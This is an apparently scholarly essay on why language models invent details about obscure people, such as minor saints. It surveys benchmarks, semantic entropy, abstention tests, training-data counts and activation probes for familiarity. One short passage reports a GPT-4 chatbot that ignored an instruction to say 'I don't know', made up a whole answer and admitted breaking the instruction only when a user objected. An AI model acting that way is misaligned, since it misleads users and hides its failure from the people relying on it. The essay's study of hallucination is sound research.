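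Another error looks more like the use of a template that can produce a new category for any language. When the librarians told ChatGPT that the collection was multilingual, it proposed the categories "Sīrah in Arabic", "Sīrah in Persian" and "Sīrah in Azerbaijani". *Sīrah* means biography of the Prophet, and El Ganadi writes that Islamic bibliography has no tradition of dividing it by language.

Picture generators can show a similar split between formula and content. El Ganadi examined images of Islamic manuscripts that Gemini generated in March 2026. In several of them, the opening formula, "In the name of God, the Merciful, the Compassionate", was correct or nearly correct, but the rest of the writing only looked like Arabic or Persian and had no meaning. She suggests that the system had learned the formula because it appears in so many manuscripts, while the main text differs from one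 to the next. The equivalent from a language model would be a Life with the right opening and closing formulas and invented events between them, which would be much harder to notice because the model writes real sentences.

The project also built a chatbot on GPT-4 and told it to reply "I don't know" when it lacked information. It still often guessed, and in one case it made up its entire answer to a question outside its subject. It did not say it had broken the instruction until a user objected.

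### Invented archival references

Archivists have met the same problem. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives cover wars and relief work, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents, and platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". Both names combine common words from the field, much as a stock saint's Life combines common episodes.

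The ICRC thinks the risk is greatest where historical sources are incomplete or don't cover the subject, because a chatbot will then supply plausible details. That fits the theory of thin records, but the notice's claim that these tools always produce an answer is too strong, since some models in the earlier tests of obscure subjects declined more often than they answered.

The notice contains no measurements, but Vergano reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. That figure includes every question generated with ChatGPT, and only some of those contain false citations. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, says it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Published books appear in many catalogues, but a single letter may be in a box that nobody has fully described.

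### Filling gaps on purpose

Some scholars want to imagine what the archives leave out, and a model's ability to invent could help them. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of Saidiya Hartman, who writes about slavery and its archives. Institutions that took part in slavery also shaped which records survived, so historians who accept only well-documented stories repeat the original omission. In response, Hartman uses "critical fabulation", writing about what might have happened while staying close to the surviving evidence and keeping speculation separate from fact.

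Sui and colleagues tested whether models could suggest plausible events for the gaps in real lives. They needed people who were almost absent from a model's training text, so they used OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. They started with 20,686 documents by and about Black writers and thinkers, and discarded those with 100 or more sentence matches in the training text. They then kept names that occurred in at least three of the remaining documents but fewer than 100 times in the training text. After removing people mentioned only in passing, they had 156 names.

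Another model, o3, turned the documents about each person into a timeline, typically with six events of one sentence each. The researchers hid one event, gave its date range, and asked 18 models to fill it in. A program accepted a guess if its meaning was similar enough to that of the real event. The researchers set the similarity threshold using one person's judgements on a sample of 30 timelines.

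Most models scored below 50%. GPT-5-chat had the best result, 59.7%, when the prompt also named the type of event. OLMo-2's results did not differ significantly from those of comparable models whose training text is private, so the researchers found no sign that those models were relying on memorized answers.

On average, models correctly guessed 44.8% of events about a person's role, such as a job or position, and 24.9% of those about thoughts and opinions. This gap is roughly what we would expect if models rely on typical careers, though the surrounding events also give more clues about a job than about a private opinion. Accuracy fell from 45% for events at the start of a timeline to 34% for those at the end.

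The prompts asked for a guess, and some deliberately encouraged invention, so these scores don't show how often a model would invent an event unasked. An accepted guess also only has to resemble the real event and may still contain a wrong name or place. The models had the date range and every other event on the timeline, yet even the best missed about 40% of the time. A model given only a saint's name and feast day would have far less information.

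Sui and colleagues argue that such guesses can be useful if a model offers several possibilities and scholars check them against the evidence. This is reasonable, and fabrication can still be treated as a fault, because a guess labelled as a guess is not stated as fact. But the label can get lost. Agnellus explained in one chapter how he had composed some of his bishops' Lives, but a reader who copied out only the Life of an early bishop would have had no warning.

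The method could also work against its purpose. Hartman wants stories that differ from the authorised version of history, but a language model's most likely suggestion is usually a typical one, and could give an unusual person a conventional life, as hagiographers did.

### A test that would isolate the question

To find out whether the conventions of saints' lives cause extra fabrication, researchers would have to compare saints with secular people who appear equally rarely in a model's training text. They could start with a model whose training text is public, as Sui and colleagues did, and count the passages about each person. A search for names alone can mix up people who share a name, so someone would need to read a sample of the passages to check who they are about.

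They would then pair each obscure saint with a secular figure, such as a banker or town official, from the same region and century and with about the same number of mentions. The pairs should also match in the number of different facts those mentions contain, since copied passages add no new facts. A second set of pairs, of famous saints and famous secular figures, would show how much of the difference between saints and secular figures depends on obscurity.

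A cleaner comparison would use invented people, each named in two versions, such as "St Aldemar of Corvenne" and "Aldemar of Corvenne, a banker". A search would first confirm that the training text contains neither. Any consistent difference between the two would have to come from the description.

The model would answer the same questions about every person in the test, such as the year and place of death and the mother's name, and write a short biography of each. It would have no access to search and could answer "I don't know". Some questions should also be about whether the person existed, because models invent more readily when the wording assumes that they did.

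| Comparison | What it holds constant | What more fabrication in the first group would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented saints and invented bankers** | The name, and the absence of any text | Calling someone a saint encourages a model to answer |
| **Obscure saints and obscure secular people** | Number of mentions, region and century | The pattern matters for real people too |
| **Obscure saints and famous saints** | The type of story | A thin record matters |

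Comparing the four groups of real people would also show whether a thin record increases fabrication more when it is patterned. Suppose a model fabricates in 50% of its answers about obscure saints and 20% of those about famous ones, a gap of 30 points. If the rates for obscure and famous secular people are 40% and 20%, the gap is 20 points. The 10-point difference between the gaps is the extra effect of a record being both thin and patterned.

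With one question about each person, the test would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Asking several questions about each person would help, but less than asking the same number of questions about different people, since a model's answers about one person are likely to be related.

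Graders would first choose the texts to search, then mark each claim as attested, legendary or found nowhere. They would count abstentions separately and report fabrications both as a share of all questions and as a share of answers given. They would also record when a claim belonged to a namesake, to separate borrowing from other kinds of invention.

Comparing saints with bankers is complicated by legends, which few bankers have. A model can repeat claims from a saint's traditional Life and have them counted as supported, which could make its answers about saints look better. The researchers should therefore report the results twice, once accepting legends as support and once accepting only historical evidence. They should also note whether the model identified legends as such.

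People would have to do much of this grading. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect false answers in Arabic. The best system scored 0.77 on new questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rules limited systems to 13 billion parameters and barred them from looking anything up. A larger model with the relevant texts in front of it would probably do better, but it might still accept a stock episode because it sounds right.

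Researchers cannot assign real people to be saints, so even careful matching would leave some doubt about why models treat them differently. They can assign the label to invented names, which makes the two parts of the test more useful together. Suppose models invented dates equally often for Aldemar the saint and Aldemar the banker, but fabricated more about real saints than about their secular pairs. The word "saint" would then probably not be the cause. A more likely cause would be something the matching had missed, such as the number of better-known saints who share the same name.

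## Can a model tell from its own answers that it knows little?

A model's answers can show, to some extent, that it has little information. If it gives a different answer each time someone repeats a question, it probably lacks the information, and a program can measure that variation without consulting any sources. The method fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. That could happen often with saints, because the model may base its guess on the same story pattern every time, but there seem to be no measurements of how often it happens with saints' lives.

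A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it can't. The methods below try to find this boundary from the model's output by asking how confident it is, estimating its chance of success before it answers, or comparing several of its answers.

### Asking for a confidence figure

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models with up to 52 billion parameters to state how confident they were that they could answer a question, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. This was one of several approaches they tried. They hoped it would work on new kinds of question after a few examples, but saw no major gains in early experiments and moved on.

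They also had models answer a question and then judge whether the proposed answer was true, using the probability of "True" as the confidence score. Without examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50%, so they were little help. The scores became more useful when the prompt included examples, or when the model was given five of its own answers before judging one of them.

More recent models can recognize that they know little when the question is simple. In the test with invented microbes, the leading models almost never claimed to know much about them, though the weakest often did. Reasoning before answering may not help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

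### Estimating the chance of success in advance

Before a model answers a question, Kadavath and colleagues' best-known method estimates the chance that the model knows the answer. For each question in a large trivia set, they sampled 30 answers from a model and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the model's chance of knowing the answer was 67%. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict this figure from the question alone.

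The estimates were scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher estimate than one it can't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on trivia, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. The percentages it gave were also unreliable on new tasks, and mostly too low.

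The estimate did vary with obscurity and evidence. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

However, a model can have a high chance of answering correctly without any knowledge of the subject. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random. Similarly, a high estimate for "Did this monk fast?" could be correct even if the model is only following the template, so the method would need training questions that a model can't answer that way.

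### Measuring how far the answers differ

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. A program samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. "He died in Rome" and "Rome is where he died" therefore count as one answer. The program then calculates

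SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

summed over the groups *c*. *P*(*c*) is the total probability that the model gives to the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. When a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where St Martin of Corvenne died, the invented bishop known only from one line in a calendar. Three answers say Rome, two say Tours, two say Corvenne, and Lyon, Arles and Ravenna get one each. Then

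SE = −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.361 + 0.644 + 0.691 ≈ 1.70

The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ. A score of 1.70 is a good reason to distrust any one of these answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using ten answers per question. The method's average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.79. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69.

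They also ran a small test on people much like minor historical figures. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the program measured how much these answers and the original claim differed from one another. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most saints in a medieval calendar have thinner records than these 21 people, so the result may not apply to them.

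The program can also group answers incorrectly. When one of the models dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different and wrongly flagged the answer. It would make the same error with a martyr who died "in Palestine" in some answers and "at Caesarea" in others. Ten replies of "I don't know" would also have an entropy of zero, so abstentions need separate treatment.

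### When the answers agree but are wrong

Now suppose that nine of the ten answers say Martin died at Corvenne and one says Tours. The entropy is

SE = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

The model now appears to know the answer, but the calendar doesn't record where Martin died. The model could have taken "Corvenne" from the question and assumed that a bishop dies in his own town. The answer is a fabrication even if Martin did die there. The same kind of guess would be wrong for the real martyr Procopius, who was a reader at Scythopolis but died at Caesarea.

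Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random numbers used in sampling. They say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

Consistent errors are well documented in other subjects. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. Larger models made fewer errors in total, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 on consistent errors, compared with 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied.

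The low scores follow almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors, because answers that all agree have an entropy of about zero. Other methods also did worse on consistent errors, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53–0.75 on these errors and 0.67–0.85 on the rest.

Comparing answers from different models may help expose errors that one model makes consistently. A 70-billion-parameter model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter model from another family consistently got wrong. The comparison could work less well for saints, because two models trained on many saints' Lives may have learned the same template and so make the same guess.

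Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes consistent errors, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may be one cause. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supports this with a test on questions that people often get wrong, in which semantic entropy scored only 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Legends should cause the same difficulty. A model that has learned the story of Procopius the soldier may repeat it in every sample, and that agreement would show only that the model had learned the legend.

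The closest evidence on places comes from *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which asked models for the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. GPT-3.5's wrong answers came from a small set of cities. The number of different wrong answers was 13% of the number of errors, compared with 79% for questions about film directors. The wrong cities were also better known than the correct ones. The median wrong answer had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the median correct birthplace.

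This looks much like guessing from a pattern, though some repetition is expected because many players can share a birthplace. Ni and colleagues took only one answer per question, so their result shows that a model gives the same wrong city for many different people, but not whether it would repeat that city if asked about one person ten times.

Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, turning their reasoning mode on and off without changing their parameters, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If all the answers about Martin count as wrong, this probability is 0.11 for the scattered set and 0.80 for the set where nine agree.

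It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on difficult science questions. The reasoning models also made fewer errors, so Althoubi found that taking the most common answer worked about as well overall with reasoning as without it. None of the tests covered obscure biographical facts. If the effect extends to saints, consistent answers from a reasoning model about where a martyr died would be weaker evidence that those answers are correct.

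### Tests that count admissions of ignorance

Another approach is to test whether models decline to answer when they should. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested this using questions about real subjects from Wikipedia and requests to describe things that don't exist. The table shows four of the 13 models it tested.

| | Declined questions about real subjects | Wrong, when it answered them | Treated invented things as real |
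|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 57% | 27% | 7% |
| **Claude 3 Sonnet** | 57% | 56% | 37% |
| **GPT-4o** | 4% | 45% | 42% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 8% | 81% | 86% |

Llama and Claude declined equally often on questions about real subjects, but Llama's refusals were much better targeted. Claude still described over a third of the invented subjects. Llama's error rate on the questions it answered also stayed fairly steady from well-known subjects to obscure ones, as we would expect if it declined mainly where it would have been wrong.

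GPT-4o accepted 66% of invented species and medicine names made by recombining parts of real ones, but only 19% of invented businesses, events and products. The other models whose results Bang and colleagues break down showed the same gap. Models may also readily accept invented saints, because names such as "St Martin of Corvenne" follow a formula, as species names do. But the two sets of names tested also differ in subject, so the formula may not be the reason for the gap.

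These models date from 2024. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, the newest from August 2025, on random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The models had to write an overview of each subject in about 200 words, including three particular facts. A program first checked whether the overview resembled the subject's Wikipedia description, then whether it gave the three facts correctly.

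| | Declined | Overview did not fit the subject | Requested facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 2% | 14% | 27% |
| **GPT-oss-20B** | 56% | 50% | 52% |

The last two columns leave out questions that a model declined, and the final column also leaves out overviews that failed the first check. GPT-oss-20B declined over half the questions, yet half of the overviews it did write did not fit the subject. A model that often declines may therefore still be unreliable when it answers.

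The larger models usually described the right subject but often failed on details. This could especially mislead someone reading about an obscure saint, because an accurate description of the saint makes an invented date or companion more believable. But Robertson and colleagues count a missing fact as an error, so the last column overstates how often the models invented something.

None of these tests includes a model released in 2026. The more recent Gemini 3.6 Flash still sometimes failed to abstain when asked about the invented things in *PHANTOMBENCH*.

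### What happens when a prompt invites "I don't know"?

In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how much such an invitation changes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each question in different wordings and with different instructions and sampling settings. They sorted the questions that a model first got wrong into three kinds:

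- a semantic illusion, if any of the variations produced the right answer
- expressed uncertainty, if none did but the model said at least once that it was unsure
- a confabulation, if the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues. If a model's answer in every variation is that Procopius died at Scythopolis, Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not, because the answer doesn't vary.

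With instructions only to answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

The invitation clearly helps, but less than the fall from 36% to 4% suggests. If the model expresses doubt in even one variation of a question, that question leaves the confabulation group, even if the model answers all the other variations confidently. Someone who asks about a saint once might get one of those confident answers.

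Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the confabulations that remained, and gave their highest scores to answers in which the model had already said it was unsure. Signals from inside the model detected confabulations better than its stated doubt did, which is a reason to look at a model's activations as well as its answers.

### Checking the training text

People who know what text a model was trained on could try to predict its errors from that text. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* with RedPajama, a family of models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often short sequences of tokens from each question and answer appeared in that text.

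These counts were weak evidence by themselves. When the model had to answer from memory, counts based on the question had an AUROC of about 0.6. The model's probability for its own answer was a better guide, and adding the counts helped a little. On trivia questions, adding them raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. On a harder set taken from Google searches, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a cut-off on the answer's probability alone already reached 64.2%, and results on this set varied a lot between runs.

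Very common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to "memorized or templated patterns". In the examples they print, the model did not answer at all and merely repeated the label that introduces each question in the prompt. The finding is therefore little evidence about story templates, such as the stock episodes of a saint's Life.

Phrases such as "St Martin" and "died at" are also common no matter which Martin a question is about, so counting how often two names appear together should work better, as it did in the earlier tests of rare facts.

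Ni and colleagues did this using Wikipedia, and combined the counts with how well known the question's subject and the model's answer were. Across six models and three sets of questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Part of that drop may come from lower confidence in all answers, right or wrong, and their measure of how well confidence matched correctness improved less, from 77% to 84%. For a saint known from one line in a calendar, a low count would be a useful warning that the model is guessing. The count would be less useful for a famous legendary saint, whose name may appear beside the same invented detail in hundreds of texts.

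## Do a model's internal activations mark an unfamiliar name?

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, usually differ between well-known and unfamiliar names. Researchers can detect the difference before the model starts its answer. In some models, though, this signal hardly separates well-known people from barely known ones, and it poorly predicts whether a particular claim is true. None of the studies below set out to test saints, so any conclusion about saints is an inference from results on athletes, writers, films, cities and similar subjects.

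### How a probe reads activations

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read one property from that list. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for recalling references.

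Suppose a layer had only three activations, and training gave the probe weights of 2, −3 and 1, with *b* at zero. If the activations at the end of "Martin of Tours" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the total is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 and the score is 0.83. If the activations for the invented "Martin of Corvenne" are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is −1.0 and the score is 0.27. The probe would class Martin of Tours as familiar and Martin of Corvenne as unfamiliar.

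Researchers find the weights by labeling some names as known or unknown and letting a program adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels. They then test the probe on other names, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred names by chance. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether a name is known, but not that the model uses it.

For a probe, the AUROC from the last section is the share of pairs of one known and one unknown name in which the known name gets the higher score. If three known names score 0.83, 0.70 and 0.40, and three unknown names score 0.50, 0.27 and 0.10, the known name scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

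AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't measure differences within each group, so a probe could separate real names from invented ones perfectly without ranking famous people above obscure ones.

### Latents for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder can find patterns in activations without any labels. It is a small network that converts the model's list of numbers into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

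*a*(*x*) = JumpReLU(*xW*_enc + *b*_enc), and *x* ≈ *a*(*x*)*W*_dec + *b*_dec

Each entry in *a*(*x*) is a latent. The JumpReLU function sets a latent to zero unless it is above a learned threshold. Training penalises the network for rebuilding *x* badly and for using many latents at once, so a single latent often has a readable meaning. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

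Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that respond to known or unknown names in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested what each model knew about 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata by having it complete statements about attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

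They then gave each latent a separation score, based on its activity at the last token of the name. A latent that is active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones has a score of 0.85. To find latents that work for all kinds of entity, they ranked each one by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers, and in the smaller Gemma model the scores peaked around layer 9.

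In their examples from that model, one latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latent was active on 53% of these songs in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The "known" latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The "unknown" latent was active more often in all three models, as expected, but in the Gemma models it missed nearly half of the songs that should have been new. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

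Obscure names are harder to predict, so Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents simply react to surprising tokens. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the token (at most 0.07).

The discarded entities are a bigger problem for applying the result to saints. If a model gets a saint's feast day right and everything else wrong, the saint belongs to neither group, so the study provides little evidence about names for which a model has learned only a few facts.

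### Estimating how much a model knows

A probe can also estimate how much a model knows about a subject. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, wrote about five questions on each, and recorded the share that a model answered correctly. They then gave the model only the words "This document describes" and the subject's name. They trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the name, about three-quarters of the way through the network.

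For six older models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B, the predictions correlated with the true shares at 0.58–0.68. A similar probe predicted how much of a biography the person's Wikipedia page would support, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 for the two models tested.

Raw page views are a crude measure of popularity because a few famous subjects have enormous counts, so comparing the probe with them can exaggerate its advantage. Their correlation with accuracy on the questions was at most 0.32. When Gottesman and Geva used a measure based on the logarithm of page views, its correlation with one model's biography scores rose to 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66.

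When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on the Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the probe's scores for those entities rose, while scores for others tended to fall. This is stronger evidence that the probe measures what the model knows, because the entities had not become any more famous.

Frequency in the training text also affects how a model represents facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For some relations, a single linear transformation, *Ws* + *b*, turns the model's representation *s* of almost any subject into its representation of the answer. The same *W* and *b* map "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens" to "guitar".

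Merullo and colleagues measured how well this worked for 24 relations in two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training text is public. The transformation's quality correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together in that text (0.82) than with how often the subjects appeared at all (0.66). The transformation was nearly perfect once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. How early in training a model reached that number made no difference.

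A model may be able to recall facts about a minor saint even though few of them will appear 1,000 times in its training data. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, but the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples. It did so even though the linear transformation worked in only 44% of cases.

The researchers also used these measurements to estimate how often a term had occurred in training. For the answers in each relation, their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. They estimated 59 mentions of Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, and the true number was 48. For the constellation Boötes they estimated 974,550, and the true number was 2,817. Their estimates of how often a subject and its answer appeared together, which is the more useful count for rare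 facts, were barely better than guessing the average.

### Graded familiarity in Polish models

The most detailed evidence about obscure names comes from two studies of Polish people and places. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. A probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99–1.00).

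Brzezinka also measured how concentrated a model's activity is in a few of its neurons, which requires no labelled examples. Among athletes, this measure separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97–1.00, but obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70–0.82. By this measure, obscure real athletes were much closer to invented athletes than to famous ones.

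A larger study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), replaced "famous" and "obscure" with a scale. It used 1,200 real entities with articles in Polish Wikipedia and 240 invented names with about the same number of tokens, both split evenly across the same four groups. Within each group, 30 real entities came from each of ten bands of page views. Brzezinka asked twelve models, in Polish, who or what each one was, and read the activations at the last token of the question.

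The probe learned to separate the invented names from those in the three most popular bands. Brzezinka then calculated the rank correlation between the probe's scores and page views for all the real entities. A correlation of 1 would mean that more popular entities always score higher, and 0 would mean that scores show no overall tendency to rise or fall with popularity. The table gives the correlation for each family, along with the AUROC for telling real names from invented ones in a subset of the data.

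| | Correlation with page views, smallest model | Correlation with page views, largest model | AUROC for real or invented, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bielik (developed for Polish)** | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| **PLLuM (adapted to Polish)** | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| **Gemma 4 (multilingual)** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| **Qwen3 (multilingual)** | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

Across the twelve models, the correlation was 0.28–0.57 for those adapted to Polish and at most 0.11 for the others. Yet Gemma and Qwen3 were not much worse than the Polish-adapted models at telling real names from invented ones. A model could show a weak correlation and still separate the two groups if it scored invented names at about 0.2 and real names at about 0.8, regardless of popularity.

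Polish training probably explains the split. Two PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text, so Brzezinka could compare them with the originals. The correlation rose from 0.102 in Mistral NeMo to 0.277 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 in its PLLuM version. These pairs are better evidence than the comparison between families, because models in one family share much of their training data, which makes the twelve models closer to four independent cases. Size does not explain the split, since the smallest Bielik model had a much more graded signal than a Qwen3 model nine times as large.

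Gemma and Qwen3 may still represent degrees of familiarity, because Brzezinka's probe learned only to tell popular names from invented ones. A probe trained on all ten bands, much as Gottesman and Geva trained theirs on shares of correct answers, might have found a gradation that this one missed. Polish page views may also be a poor measure of how often a name appeared in these models' training data. If a model was trained on little Polish text, a popular Polish singer might have appeared in it almost as rarely as an obscure one, and a flat signal would then be accurate.

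The models' answers fit that explanation, at least for Qwen3. Brzezinka collected five answers about each of 240 real entities, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether they were correct. Bielik 11B was right 6% of the time in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular, so its accuracy rose with its familiarity signal. Qwen3 14B reached only 16% in the most popular band. Gemma 4 12B often refused to answer, and the judge marked most refusals as correct. When Gemma answered, its accuracy rose unevenly from 0% to 25%.

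Popularity could cause both familiarity and correct answers. However, the familiarity score still helped predict wrong answers from Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type.

### Real but barely known

A model may have learned nothing about a real saint who is known only from one line in a calendar. If the model's signal separates only real names from invented ones, it could group this saint with Martin of Tours. Someone using the signal to decide when to trust the model would then trust its claims about the saint. A graded signal would place the saint close to the invented names, which is a more useful warning even though the saint existed. Brzezinka notes that a model can represent an entity as existing without having any usable facts about it.

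The form of a saint's name could also mislead a probe. In the Polish data, a classifier that used only the letters in the names distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. The probes scored higher, at 0.86–0.93, but part of their performance may come from spelling. A probe might therefore classify a formulaic name such as "St Martin of Corvenne" as familiar even if it never appeared in the model's training data.

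Saints also have different names in different languages, but these studies did not test such variants. Brzezinka changed the language of the question from Polish to English but kept the names in Polish. A probe trained on questions in one language and tested on new names in the other language's questions kept 98–100% of its AUROC in the Bielik models but only 74–93% in the Gemma 4 models.

If a model has some sign that a name is unfamiliar, it could give a vaguer answer. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models have the information to do this. The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", along with versions that replaced the real names with invented ones from similar backgrounds. In a sample, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training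 text, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

A probe trained on activations at the end of the name separated real subjects from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers, much like the latents in Gemma. Another language model wrote the invented names, so the probe may have detected that model's style as well as unfamiliarity.

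Another probe, placed just before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be specific, like "Victoria", or general, like "a region in Australia". It did no better than chance in the early layers but became accurate in later ones. Both pieces of information were therefore available before the models answered, yet they still usually gave specific answers about invented people. The larger models assigned higher probability, on average, to wrong specific answers than to correct general ones.

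Pythia models are base models with no training in admitting ignorance, so a model trained as an assistant might behave differently. For an obscure martyr, the equivalent of "a region in Australia" would be "somewhere in the eastern empire".

### Familiarity and truth

A familiar name can still lead to a false statement. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. For example, training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. A model can use that association to produce a true statement about his life there or the false statement that he was born there, and the internal process is much the same.

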